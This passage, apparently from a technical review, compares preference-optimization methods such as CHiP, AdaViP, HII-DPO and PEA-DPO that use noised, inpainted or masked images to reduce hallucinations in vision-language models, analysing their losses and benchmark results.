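Zhu and colleagues conclude that medium distortion works best. They argue that random flips distort the image too little and strong noise distorts it too much, while weak noise and the MoCo recipe produce the most useful "hard" rejected answers.

The ranking depends almost entirely on MM-Vet, because the six POPE scores are within 0.3 points of one another. Mirroring produced a gain nearly half as large as the best one, even though most answers remain true of a mirrored image. Zhu and colleagues suspect that mirroring makes text harder to read, which is plausible because their questions come from TextVQA and OCR-VQA, datasets about text in images and on book covers.

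Other results suggest that MM-Vet scores depend on more than the quality of the rejected answers. Changing only the rank of the adapter, the small set of added weights that DPO trains, moved the score between 32.8 and 37.2, a wider range than the differences between the six distortions. SeVa also made the model's answers longer, and a GPT-4 grader may give higher scores for the extra detail. The gains on hallucination tests were smaller. On SHR, which estimates the share of hallucinated content, the rate fell from 36.7% to 34.9% for the 7B model and from 37.2% to 36.6% for the 13B model.

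The final SeVa-7B model used 800 noise steps, and its scores match the "weak noise" row on every benchmark the two tables share, so "weak noise" probably means 800 steps. On the linear schedule, 800 steps would leave only 4% of the image's amplitude, which would be strong noise, so Zhu and colleagues most likely used a schedule that adds noise more slowly.

*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the same idea to its limit by removing the image altogether and asking the model to answer from the text. The blind answer reliably shows what the model would guess without looking, and it becomes an additional rejected answer in a DPO loss that includes the original image. The method assumes that the blind answer is worse, but a blind guess can be correct. For example, a model that has never seen the desk may still say that the mug stands next to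 the laptop.

### CHiP: the noised image as the altered image

*CHiP* (ICLR 2025) uses a copy of the original image, noised to step 500, directly in its image preference loss.

CHiP combines this loss with three losses on the answers. The first is ordinary DPO. The second gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the preferred and rejected answers. The third compares, token by token, how far the model has moved from the reference model on each answer. CHiP has no anchor like the one in mDPO, so only the answer losses counteract a mislabelled image pair.

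The training data are about 5,000 examples from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of image descriptions. These data suit the second loss because the segments that differ are mostly the corrections. The experiments use LLaVA-1.6-7B and Muffin-13B, an older open model.

On Object HalBench, LLaVA's response-level hallucination rate was 14.1% before training, 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Muffin's was 21.5% before training, 13.1% after DPO and 6.2% after CHiP. On AMBER, 38.9% of LLaVA's responses contained a hallucination after DPO and 24.5% after CHiP, but coverage dropped from 61.0% to 57.8%. Scores on six general benchmarks, including science questions and multimodal reasoning, changed little.

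These figures compare DPO with all four losses together. The ablation on LLaVA separates the contribution of the noised images:

| Losses | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 11.0% | 6.6% | 43.8% |
| DPO and image loss | 9.8% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| DPO and both finer text losses | 9.2% | 5.8% | 42.4% |
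| All four | 4.9% | 3.2% | 39.6% |

The image loss lowered the response-level rate by only 1.3 points when added to ordinary DPO. That is about four of the 300 descriptions, well within the sampling error. It lowered the rate by 4.3 points, about twice the sampling error, when added to all three text losses. So the noised images seem to help mainly when combined with the finer text losses.

*CHiP* doesn't establish why the combination works so well. The segment-level loss may identify which words were wrong, while the image loss trains the model to base those words on the picture. The interaction could also be partly due to chance, since the ablation gives only one figure for each combination. Either way, most of the drop from 11.0% to 4.9% can't be attributed to the noise alone.

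### Searching for the right amount of noise

Both CHiP and SeVa did best with an intermediate amount of noise. *CHiP* compared models trained with different numbers of noise steps, and 500 steps gave the lowest hallucination rates on Object HalBench. Its explanation is that with fewer steps, the two images are too alike for it to be clear which should be preferred. With more steps, most of the image is gone, and the model can tell the copy from the original too easily to learn much from the comparison.

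This matches how the loss behaves on mislabelled pairs and on easy ones. The gradient fades faster on easy pairs with CHiP's β = 0.5 than with the common value of 0.1. When the two log-ratios differ by 10, the gradient weight is 27% with β = 0.1 and 0.7% with β = 0.5. The best step count may therefore depend on β as well as on the schedule, and a developer who changes either would need to repeat the search.

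Zhu and colleagues found the best MM-Vet scores between about 500 and 800 noise steps, and chose 800 for the 7B model and 500 for the 13B model. The reward gap between preferred and rejected answers grew steadily with the noise, so stronger noise made the pairs easier to separate.

The two searches agree less closely than they appear to. SeVa needs enough noise to change what the model writes. With more noise than that, the rejected answers have flaws the model would never produce with a clean image, so training against them has little effect. CHiP needs noise that weakens the evidence for a fixed answer without making the noisy copy obvious. The same step count could suit both purposes only by coincidence, and without a shared noise schedule, the two step counts may add different amounts of noise.

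Both searches also used a benchmark that appears in the main results. This tends to make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it would on new data.

### MFPO: noise on selected objects

Jiang and colleagues also added noise, but only to parts of the image. Their method, MFPO, builds a graph whose nodes are the words of the preferred answer. Links between words depend on how close they are in the text and how similar they are in meaning. A ranking algorithm similar to PageRank then selects the most central words. For "The red mug is to the left of the laptop", these would probably be "mug" and "laptop".

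MFPO uses a modified version of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, to find the region for each keyword. It then adds noise only inside those regions. If the model finds no region for any keyword, MFPO adds noise to the whole image.

Unlike random cropping, local noise ties the alteration to the answer. If the answer is about the mug, the desk and the window stay sharp, so the model has less reason to lower the probability of true statements about them. Noise can hide the word printed on the mug, but it doesn't hide positions well, because two grainy patches on a sharp desk still show which object is on the left. The border of each patch also marks the image as altered.

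MFPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 13.4%, while mDPO reached 35.7%. Jiang and colleagues trained MFPO on RLHF-V, sorting the examples by the model's uncertainty and starting with the easy ones. The mDPO experiments used data from Silkie. The 22-point difference therefore reflects the data and the training order as well as the altered images.

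A closer comparison is possible with CHiP, because both teams also trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on RLHF-V data.

| Measure | MFPO, noise on selected regions | CHiP, noise on the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response level | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 45% | 39.6% |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| AMBER coverage | 58.8% | 57.8% |

CHiP did better on the first two measures and MFPO on the last two. The text losses differ, and the two papers report slightly different scores for the untrained model, but the results don't suggest that placing the noise carefully has a large general advantage.

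On MMHal-Bench, MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on questions with false premises from 1.08 to 3.67 out of six, a gain similar to mDPO's on the same kind of question. The counting score stayed at 2.25 and the comparison score fell slightly, but the benchmark has too few questions of each type for small changes to be meaningful.

### Does noise make the answer wrong?

Mild noise leaves an answer such as "The mug is red" true and only makes a viewer less certain of it. For large objects, the viewer may be only slightly less certain.

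Zhou and colleagues write in the POVID paper that the noise should leave the image easily recognisable to people. This is sensible when the noise only has to provoke a wrong answer, because the error is then in the text. But if an image preference pair keeps the same answer for both images, a recognisable altered image still supports that answer, so the pair is mislabelled.

SeVa gives a rough measure of how often noise leaves a model's answer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues started with 16,000 image–question pairs and discarded about half because the two answers were identical. Many of the questions ask for details such as a book's title or author, which a model can hardly guess without reading the cover, so in many of these cases the evidence must have survived the noise. CHiP describes no comparable filter. Its training answers are long descriptions, so many of its pairs are probably partly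 mislabelled.

Using noise can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a model should be less confident when the evidence is weaker, even if the statement is true. If it would describe the mug in the same words with or without a clear view, lowering the answer's probability under noise corrects this. Jiang and colleagues' finding that heavy noise reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance by only 9% suggests that some models need this correction. But the loss doesn't specify how much confidence is appropriate, so it applies the same correction to a model that already responds to noise correctly.

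The other problem is that noise leaves a detectable trace in every altered image. In POVID's example, the model completes a sentence about a knife and one other object. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than the correct word, "plate". With stronger noise, the most likely word is "pixel". The model evidently detects the noise before any preference training, so it can use the noise as a shortcut for telling the two images apart.

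A model that learned this shortcut would become less confident about grainy pictures, such as photographs taken at night, and no better at checking clean ones. Hallucinations fell on ordinary photographs, which suggests that LLaVA learned more than this from CHiP. But it may also have become worse at describing noisy photographs, which none of the four hallucination benchmarks in *CHiP* is designed to test.

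## Removing an object and inpainting the gap: AdaViP and HII-DPO

Noise makes everything in a picture harder to see. Removing one object is more precise because it leaves the rest of the picture sharp. AdaViP (April 2025) uses the picture without the object as the altered image in an image preference loss. HII-DPO (February 2026) has the model describe the edited picture and trains on the errors in its descriptions.

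### AdaViP's pipeline, step by step

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaViP*, chain together several existing models. For the photograph of the desk, the steps would look like this:

1. The Recognize Anything Model, an image tagger, lists the kinds of things in the picture, such as "desk", "laptop", "mug" and "chair".
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text as input, draws one box for each tag.
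3. The Segment Anything Model turns each box into an outline.
4. LaMa, an inpainting model, removes one outlined item at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings. This produces four candidates, each with one item missing.
5. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores the candidates. The one with the lowest score becomes the altered image.

The CLIP score compares each candidate with the preferred answer, not with the original photograph. CLIP accepts only short texts, so a language model, LLaMA-3, first splits the answer into self-contained sentences s_1, s_2 and so on. The score of candidate c_i is the sum over these sentences:

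$$\text{Score}_i = \sum_j \text{CLIP}(c_i, s_j)$$

Comparing each edited image with the answer favors the object whose removal most reduces how well the image matches the answer. If the edited images were compared with the original photograph instead, the largest visual change would be favored, which here would probably be the missing desk. The original photograph's score against the answer is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest score also has the largest drop from the original.

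Suppose the answer is "The red mug is to the left of the laptop" and the scores are 0.22 without the mug, 0.25 without the laptop, 0.27 without the desk and 0.29 without the chair. AdaViP keeps the picture without the mug, which has the lowest score. The answer describes an object missing from that picture, so the pair is correctly labelled. Removing the laptop would also have worked, but removing the chair would have produced a mislabelled pair because the answer would still be true.

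Long answers are harder to handle. Every sentence counts equally in the sum, so an object mentioned in several sentences tends to get the lowest score. If a five-sentence description mentions the mug once and the laptop three times, AdaViP will probably remove the laptop. The sentences about the window and the chair remain true of the edited image, so the pair is partly mislabelled.

AdaViP also sets no minimum drop. If none of the removals affects the answer, it still uses the candidate with the lowest score.

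### How the loss weights text and image preferences

AdaViP combines the answer pair and the image pair in a single loss. It compares the rewards (β times the log-ratio) of three combinations. Let r_w be the reward of the preferred answer given the original image, r_text that of the rejected answer given the original image, and r_image that of the preferred answer given the altered image. The loss is

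$$L_{\text{AdaViP}} = -\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_{\text{text}}}+e^{r_{\text{image}}}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends DPO's comparison of two options to a choice among several. All three rewards are zero at the start, so the loss begins at the logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

The gradient raises the probability of the preferred combination and lowers that of the other two. It divides the downward push between them using the weights

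$$w_{\text{image}} = \sigma(r_{\text{image}} - r_{\text{text}}), \qquad w_{\text{text}} = 1 - w_{\text{image}}$$

Both weights start at one half, and the combination with the higher reward then receives more of the push. With β = 0.1, if the log-ratio falls to −5 for the rejected answer and −30 for the altered image, their rewards are −0.5 and −3. The rejected answer then gets 92% of the push and the altered image 8%.

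This is sensible when the higher reward belongs to a hard negative, but a mislabelled pair can also produce the higher reward. If the mug is still visible in the altered image, r_image may stay level with r_w. When both are 0.2 and r_text is −2, the mislabelled image gets 90% of the push.

In Lu and colleagues' plots, the image weight falls rapidly early in training, and the text weight then dominates. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the visual differences early. The rapid fall also means that most of the inpainted images didn't stay hard negatives for long. The missing object may have been obvious, or the model may have learned to recognise LaMa's fill.

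### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 22,000 preference pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset, covering 13,000 images. A larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, had judged the answers. The last column below shows accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

| Model and training | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy |
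|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| 7B with DPO | 19.9% | 9.2% | 42.0% | 64.8% |
| 7B with AdaViP | 6.3% | 3.6% | 28.0% | 79.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 23.6% | 56.0% | 71.2% |
| 13B with DPO | 17.7% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 66.5% |
| 13B with AdaViP | 4.6% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 76.4% |

The abstract of *AdaViP* claims "reductions" of 93.7% and 96.4% for the 7B model, but these are the percentages of responses and mentions without hallucinations. Both hallucination rates actually fell by about 88%, which is still a large improvement.

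AdaViP beat ordinary DPO on every measure in the table except the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate of the 13B model. That difference is about four questions, so it may be due to chance. Shorter descriptions may explain part of the gain on Object HalBench, since Lu and colleagues don't report coverage on AMBER, but they can't explain the higher accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

The training data also matter a great deal. Ordinary DPO on RLAIF-V data brought the 7B model down to 19.9%, while mDPO, with cropped images and data from Silkie, reached 35.7%. Comparing AdaViP with mDPO is therefore weak evidence about how inpainting compares with cropping.

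The ablation also leaves the value of the inpainted images unclear. When Lu and colleagues added them to DPO with equal weight for the text and image preferences, accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 64.8% to 51.8%. With adaptive weights, it rose to 79.9%. They didn't test the adaptive loss with crops or noise, so the experiment shows that the weighting matters but not whether removing objects works better than a simpler alteration.

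AdaViP's loss is similar to a plain sum of the answer loss and the image loss, so a 28-point difference between their results is puzzling. As long as r_w is the highest of the three rewards, AdaViP's loss pushes each of the other two down at least half as hard as the plain sum does, and no harder. Lu and colleagues argue that with equal weights, the easy image pairs produce larger gradients and outweigh the answer pairs. But in the plain sum, the gradient from a pair already shrinks as the pair becomes easy.

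One possible explanation is that the equal-weight version put both rejected combinations inside a single σ with fixed weights. An easy image could then lower the whole loss and stop the model from learning from the answers. This version is described as DPO with equal weights, which doesn't settle whether it used a single σ.

### Which removal failures produce mislabelled pairs

Each model in the pipeline can make mistakes, and some mistakes harm training more than others. The table uses the answer "The mug is red."

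| Failure | What the altered image shows | Is the pair mislabelled? |
|---|---|---|
| The tagger or detector misses the mug | The whole mug, with some other object gone | Yes |
| CLIP gives the lowest score to the picture without the chair | The whole mug | Yes |
| The outline leaves out the handle | A red handle on the desk | Largely, since the color is still visible |
| The mug's shadow remains | A shadow with nothing casting it | No, but the shadow is a shortcut |
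| The mug's reflection remains in the laptop screen | A faint red mug | Yes, if the color is recognizable |
| The fill contains a plant | A plant in place of the mug | No |
| The fill contains another red mug | A red mug | Yes |

Repeated objects are also a problem because AdaViP draws only one box per tag. If two red mugs stand on the desk and LaMa removes one, "There is a red mug on the desk" is still true.

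To build the benchmark *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) removed objects from 500 COCO photographs to test whether models notice the change. They used the Segment Anything Model and LaMa, as AdaViP does, and widened each outline to leave a margin. Human annotators still had to sort the results and repair many kinds of defect, including leftover shadows and fragments of objects. Moon and colleagues warn that even a leftover tail is a strong clue that a cat was there. Lu and colleagues describe neither a wider margin nor a manual check of their 13,000 images, so their data probably contain similar defects.

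Shadows remain because the outline covers only the object. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *GeoRemover* that removal models trained to change only the masked area leave shadows and reflections in place, while models with more freedom may erase neighbouring objects. Several newer removal models do better in the examples in *OSOR* (2026), often suppressing shadows and reflections along with the object, though they occasionally leave faint residues or add unintended content.

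Invented content is mainly a problem for diffusion-based inpainting. *OmniEraser* (2025) shows three recent removal methods generating unwanted objects. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) traces such insertions to the random starting noise, clues in the visible part of the image, and how the model uses the text prompt. During training, diffusion models may also have to reconstruct whole hidden objects that the caption doesn't mention, which teaches them to fill gaps with objects. LaMa uses neither starting noise nor a prompt, so only the visible surroundings can lead it to add an object. Moon and colleagues also found that it removed objects better than the diffusion models they tried.

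A developer could catch many of these failures by running the detector again on the finished image and discarding the image if the mug is still detected. HII-DPO includes such a check.

### HII-DPO: images that provoke a hallucination

A model shown a kitchen tends to mention a sink, whether or not one is visible. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed objects from images and found that models often still reported them. They attribute this to training that gives models little guidance on the absence of objects. Li, Zhou and colleagues built a similar benchmark, POPEv2, by masking certain objects in models' own training images.

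Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, turned such pictures into training data. They call them hallucination-inducing images, and make them in three steps.

Grounding DINO first searches each photograph for the 80 object categories in COCO. A dictionary of synonyms maps other words to these categories, such as "sofa" to "couch". COCO has a category for cups but none for pens, so this method could remove the mug from the desk but not the pens.

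The pipeline then masks everything the detector has found in one category and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector finds nothing more. Unlike AdaViP, it therefore aims to remove every mug. Yang and colleagues name no inpainting model, and in one of their examples the trained model describes a tree trunk surrounded by black, so the gap seems to stay plain black.

Finally, the model being trained describes each masked image ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The image stays in the set only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. This threshold removes most, but not all, accidental mentions. An object that the model mentions in 30% of its descriptions on average still has about a 15% chance of passing, while one mentioned in 70% has about a 95% chance.

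A black area can still provide some evidence about what it hides. If it has the outline of a train and lies on railway tracks, both the shape and the scene make "train" a reasonable guess. The guess is still wrong as a description of what is visible, but some of these errors may come partly from the shape as well as from expectations about the scene.

### Two sentences about the same image

HII-DPO trains on pairs of sentences about the masked image. The model writes descriptions one sentence at a time, and Grounding DINO checks whether the objects in each sentence are visible. A sentence that mentions an undetected object becomes the rejected sentence in a pair. The preferred sentence follows the same earlier text but mentions only objects that the detector found.

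For the desk with the mug masked out, both descriptions might begin "The photo shows a desk with a laptop." The preferred continuation could be "A chair stands in front of the desk" and the rejected one "A red mug stands to the left of the laptop." The loss is ordinary DPO on the two continuations, given the masked image and the shared beginning.

Yang and colleagues took the sentence-by-sentence approach from SENTINEL (*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence Level Early Intervention*, 2025). This approach avoids lowering the probability of the many true sentences in a flawed description. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a response-level hallucination rate of 4.0% on Object HalBench when trained on sentence pairs, compared with 12.5% when trained on whole descriptions.

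The detector determines which sentence is treated as correct, so its errors become errors in the training data. If it misses a small but visible phone, a true sentence about the phone becomes the rejected one. It also checks only whether objects exist, so "The blue laptop is open" would be treated as correct even if the laptop is grey.

### What the HII-DPO experiments found

Yang and colleagues made their training pairs from 8,000 photographs in Visual Genome, an annotated image collection. They also built MOH, a benchmark of about 800 masked COCO images that led every model in their selection to hallucinate. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MOH column gives the share of descriptions that mention the masked object. The VQAv2 column gives scores on a general test of questions about images, and higher scores are better.

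| Training | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate | MOH descriptions | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 78.4% |
| HII-DPO without the ten-description filter | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 78.0% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 77.8% |
| SENTINEL plus masked images as altered images | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 77.0% |

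HII-DPO reduced hallucinations far below the starting level, but its lead over SENTINEL on Object HalBench is within sampling error if the test used the usual 300 descriptions. Its lead on MOH is much larger. However, the same procedure produced the MOH images and the training images, though from different photographs, so the model had already been trained on this kind of image.

The filter helped, but most of the improvement came without it. When Yang and colleagues masked random objects instead, the response-level rate still dropped from 52.7% to 9.3%. A single round of masking gave 9.2%, so repeated masking helped about as much as the filter did. The detector can still find an object that is incompletely masked, which makes its sentence labels less reliable.

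The method also worked on newer models. On Object HalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's response-level hallucination rate fell from 15.0% to 2.8%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell from 14.3% to 4.2%. General abilities changed little, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 72.0 to 69.8.

Before HII-DPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes only 3.6% of the time when asked directly whether the masked object was visible, but it mentioned the object in 47.0% of its descriptions. After training, the rates fell to 2.2% and 17.4%. The model could already detect that the object was missing, and HII-DPO mainly trained it to use this information when writing longer text.

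### The same masked images in both roles

AdaViP assumes that the original answer should become unlikely given the altered image. This holds only if the removed object matters to the answer, and even then some sentences in the answer may remain true. HII-DPO treats the altered image as a difficult test with its own correct answer. It doesn't use the original answer, so a pair can't be mislabelled just because that answer still fits the altered image.

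HII-DPO, by contrast, still has the weakness of ordinary DPO, since the model can lower the loss without using the image, for example by mentioning mugs and sinks less often in general. Its loss includes no matching pair in which the mug is visible and the sentence about it is preferred. A drop in coverage would show this, but Yang and colleagues report no coverage figures.

They also used the masked images as AdaViP does, adding image preference pairs to SENTINEL's training data in which the original photograph is preferred over the masked one. This lowered the response-level rate from 5.5% to 1.5% and more than halved the AMBER hallucination rate (last row of the table).

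Accuracy on general benchmarks fell slightly compared with SENTINEL alone, by 1.4 points on VQAv2, 1.3 on ScienceQA and 0.7 on TextVQA. Yang and colleagues blame partly mislabelled pairs. They say the model becomes briefer and less likely to give details. One would expect this from the gradient, but without coverage or length figures it is unclear how much of the lower hallucination rate comes from the model describing less.

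### Model calls per image

Neither paper reports how much computation its pipeline needs, but the pipelines allow a rough count of model calls. For a photograph with ten tags and an answer of five sentences, AdaViP needs one call to the tagger, ten each to the detector, the segmentation model and LaMa, and one to LLaMA-3. CLIP must also process the ten candidates and five sentences, for a total of 47 calls. Nearly all of these go to fairly small models, and the altered images can be reused in every later training run. But at ten tags per photograph, covering AdaViP's 13,000 photographs would require inpainting 130,000 pictures.

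HII-DPO needs fewer kinds of model but much more text generation. Every masked image requires at least two detector calls and ten full descriptions from the vision-language model. A photograph with four usable categories therefore requires at least 40 descriptions before the developer has any training pairs. The filter also depends on how the vision-language model tends to describe images, so the developer must repeat it for each new model.

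### Attributes, relations and counts

Removing an object mainly tests whether the model notices that the object is gone. If the mug is removed, the image no longer supports "The mug is red", but the model can learn this from the missing mug without paying attention to color. Similarly, it can reject "The red mug is to the left of the laptop" without checking left and right.

The *AdaViP* results fit this limitation. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 64.4 to 97.8 for the existence of objects, from 65.5 to 76.0 for attributes, and from 62.4 to 67.0 for relations. But the answer pairs account for part of this pattern, since ordinary DPO alone raised the existence score to 90.3 and lowered the relation score to 35.7.

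For counting questions, an altered image's usefulness depends on how many objects are removed. If AdaViP's single box covers one of three pens, the answer "There are three pens" becomes false while two pens remain, which makes a good hard negative. If the box covers all three, the model only has to detect that there are no pens. HII-DPO's repeated masking is always meant to remove every instance, and its detector wouldn't check the number in a sentence.

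Like cropping, removing an object can't make "There is no phone in the picture" false. A developer has to add a phone to contradict that statement, and repaint the mug to test a statement about its color.

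## Masking regions, once or in graded steps: PEA-DPO and LPOI

AdaViP uses several models in sequence to remove one object and repaint the gap. A developer can instead mask part of the photograph and leave the mask in place. This needs no inpainting model and can't add a new object by accident, but the masked area is easy to see. The main choice is which area to mask. Some systems train on several altered images per answer instead of one.

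### How PEA-DPO chooses a mask

PEA-DPO, published in August 2026, tries many random masks and keeps one. Feng and colleagues cover a random 9% of the original image and repeat this 30 times, which gives 30 candidates m_1 to m_30 with equally large masks. CLIP's image encoder turns the original and each candidate into vectors, v and v_k. The candidate least similar to the original becomes the altered image:

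$$m' = \arg\min_{m_k}\ \cos(v, v_k)$$

Since every mask has the same area, Feng and colleagues take a low similarity to mean that the mask covers important content.

The method allows any pattern of covered pixels, but the selection makes most sense if each mask is a connected region, because CLIP would barely distinguish between thirty random scatterings of single pixels. A rectangle with 30% of the picture's width and 30% of its height covers 9% of its area.

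Suppose PEA-DPO tries only four masks on the photograph of the desk. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Area covered | CLIP similarity to the original (invented) | Is "The mug is red" still visibly true? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare desk | 0.97 | Yes |
| Part of the window | 0.95 | Yes |
| The mug | 0.93 | No |
| The laptop | 0.88 | Yes |

PEA-DPO keeps the image with the laptop covered because that image has the lowest score. This choice works for the answer "The red mug is to the left of the laptop", which the altered image no longer supports, but it produces a mislabelled pair for "The mug is red".

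### What the selection rule leaves out

CLIP compares only the two images here and receives neither the question nor the answer, so the rule selects the region that matters most to the picture as a whole. In a photograph of a desk, that region is more likely to be a large laptop than a small mug, and it will hardly ever be the word printed on the mug.

If each mask is a rectangle of the size above, placed at random inside the picture, about 18% of masks cover the center of the mug. Of 30 masks, five or six would cover it on average, and the chance that none does is about 0.2%. A suitable altered image is therefore almost always available, but CLIP may not select it. AdaViP compares its candidates with the answer, and PEA-DPO could do the same with almost no extra computation.

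The mask can also act as a shortcut. PEA-DPO multiplies the covered pixels by zero, which turns them black in an ordinary image file. The original photographs have no such black patch, so the model can tell the two images apart by detecting it. A developer could make the patch less informative by covering an irrelevant area of the same size in the original.

### Two kinds of visual insensitivity

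Feng and colleagues motivate the method with the identity that splits the preference between two answers into a text-only part and a part that the image adds. They describe two ways the image's part can fail.

Across-image insensitivity means that the image's contribution barely changes when the image changes. For example, the model prefers "The mug is red" over "The mug is blue" by about the same amount whether or not the mug is visible. Within-image insensitivity means that even the correct image contributes almost nothing to the choice between the two answers. One of the paper's examples is a model that confuses a screwdriver with a toilet brush.

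They also prove a link between the two. Suppose the altered image changes each answer's log-probability by at most ε relative to no image. The altered image then contributes at most 2ε to the preference. If the original image contributes at most δ more than the altered one, its contribution is at most δ + 2ε, which is close to zero when δ and ε are both small.

The proof is correct, but its first condition rarely fits PEA-DPO's images. A photograph with 9% of its area covered still shows most of the scene, so it should change the probability of many answers considerably. The condition fits a completely black image much better.

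### A margin instead of a reference model

Feng and colleagues first write their objective as ordinary DPO plus the image preference loss, then replace it with a version that needs no reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token:

$$h(m,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \gamma_r - h(m,y_w) + h(m,y_l)\big) + \alpha \max\big(0,\ \gamma_m - h(m,y_w) + h(m',y_w)\big)$$

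The first term penalizes a gap of less than γ_r between the two answers, and the second penalizes a gap of less than γ_m between the two images. Once a pair reaches its margin, its term is zero and no longer affects training. Feng and colleagues set γ_r to 1.5, γ_m to 4.5 and α to 0.2.

Unlike the ordinary image preference loss, PEA-DPO counts any gap the model had before training, so a pair the model already separates by at least the margin has no effect on training. Below the margin, the training signal stays at full strength, whereas in DPO it weakens as the gap grows.

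The image margin of 4.5 per token is very large. To meet it, a typical token must be about 90 times as likely given the original as given the masked copy. Since no probability exceeds 1, the geometric mean token probability given the masked copy must be below about 1.1%. But words such as "is" and "the" are easy to predict from the rest of the sentence, even without an image. A model that responded only to the missing evidence could hardly reach this margin, so most image pairs, including the mislabelled ones, probably keep influencing the model's updates throughout training. The small value of α limits the harm, and 0.2 gave the best results in a search.

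### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Feng and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 22,000 preference pairs from RLAIF-V, covering 13,000 images.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 54% | 36% | not given | 31% |
| Object HalBench, response level | 53.6% | 4.3% | 46.3% | 4.3% |
| Object HalBench, mention level | 25.2% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 2.7% |
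| AMBER hallucination rate | 36.4% | 10.3% | unclear | 12.8% |
| AMBER coverage | 51.0% | 46.7% | unclear | 50.0% |

All four AMBER scores listed for the untrained 13B model are identical to those for the 7B model. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits the 13B scores.

Hallucinations fell far more than coverage did. On Object HalBench, the 7B model mentioned 52.3% of the objects present, slightly less than the 54.5% for a model trained with DAMA, another preference method. But the DAMA model hallucinated in 10.3% of its responses. General abilities changed little, with gains of two to three points on MMStar and AI2D and losses of one to two points on MMMU.

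AdaViP is comparable to PEA-DPO because it used the same amount of preference data from the same dataset. Its response-level rates on Object HalBench were at most two points higher than PEA-DPO's, a difference within sampling error. On MMHal-Bench, AdaViP did better with the 7B model and PEA-DPO with the 13B model. The two methods use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the altered images, but it gives no sign that careful inpainting works better than a plain mask.

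It is hard to tell how much the masked images contributed. An ablation on the 7B model includes two reduced versions, but their labels could mean either that the named loss was removed or that only that loss was used. Adding the image loss lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 38% to 36% (about two questions) on the first reading, and from 45% to 36% on the second. The first reading agrees better with MFPO, where the image loss alone did worse than the answer loss alone. Feng and colleagues found that their masks worked better than random blocks, rotation and crops.

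### OPA-DPO: covering scattered pixels

A mask can also cover scattered pixels instead of a region. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPA-DPO, which replaces a random 30% of the pixels with the average pixel value. This is closer to noise than to PEA-DPO's masks.

On average, the distortion leaves 137 of the 196 pixels in each of LLaVA-1.5's image patches unchanged, so the mug is still visibly red and to the left of the laptop, though the printed word is harder to read. Most pairs are therefore mislabelled, or at best train the model to be less confident when the picture is speckled.

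The main idea of OPA-DPO is to have GPT-4V correct the model's own answers, then use ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the corrected versions before preference training. Otherwise, Yang and colleagues argue, the corrections may be so unlikely under the reference model that DPO can't teach them effectively.

The image loss compares the original image with the speckled copy for both the dataset's preferred answer and GPT-4V's correction. Tokens in the correction count three times as much if they belong to a sentence where the model had misread the image. This gives more weight to the statements that depend most on the image, and partly addresses the problem of long answers that mix affected and unaffected sentences.

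Removing the image loss had these effects on LLaVA-1.5:

| Measure | 7B, full loss | 7B, no image loss | 13B, full loss | 13B, no image loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER hallucination rate | 11.6% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AMBER coverage | 47.9% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 53.1% |
| AMBER responses stuck in repetition | 0.6% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 17.1% |
| Object HalBench, response level | 13.0% | 14.7% | 16.3% | 21.3% |
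| Object HalBench, mention level | 4.3% | 9.9% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

The image loss has its most striking effect on repetition. Without it, about one response in six repeated a phrase or sentence endlessly. The repetition may explain why the mention-level rate more than doubled for the 7B model while the response-level rate barely changed, since each repetition of an invented object adds another wrong mention. Some of the apparent reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from preventing repetition.

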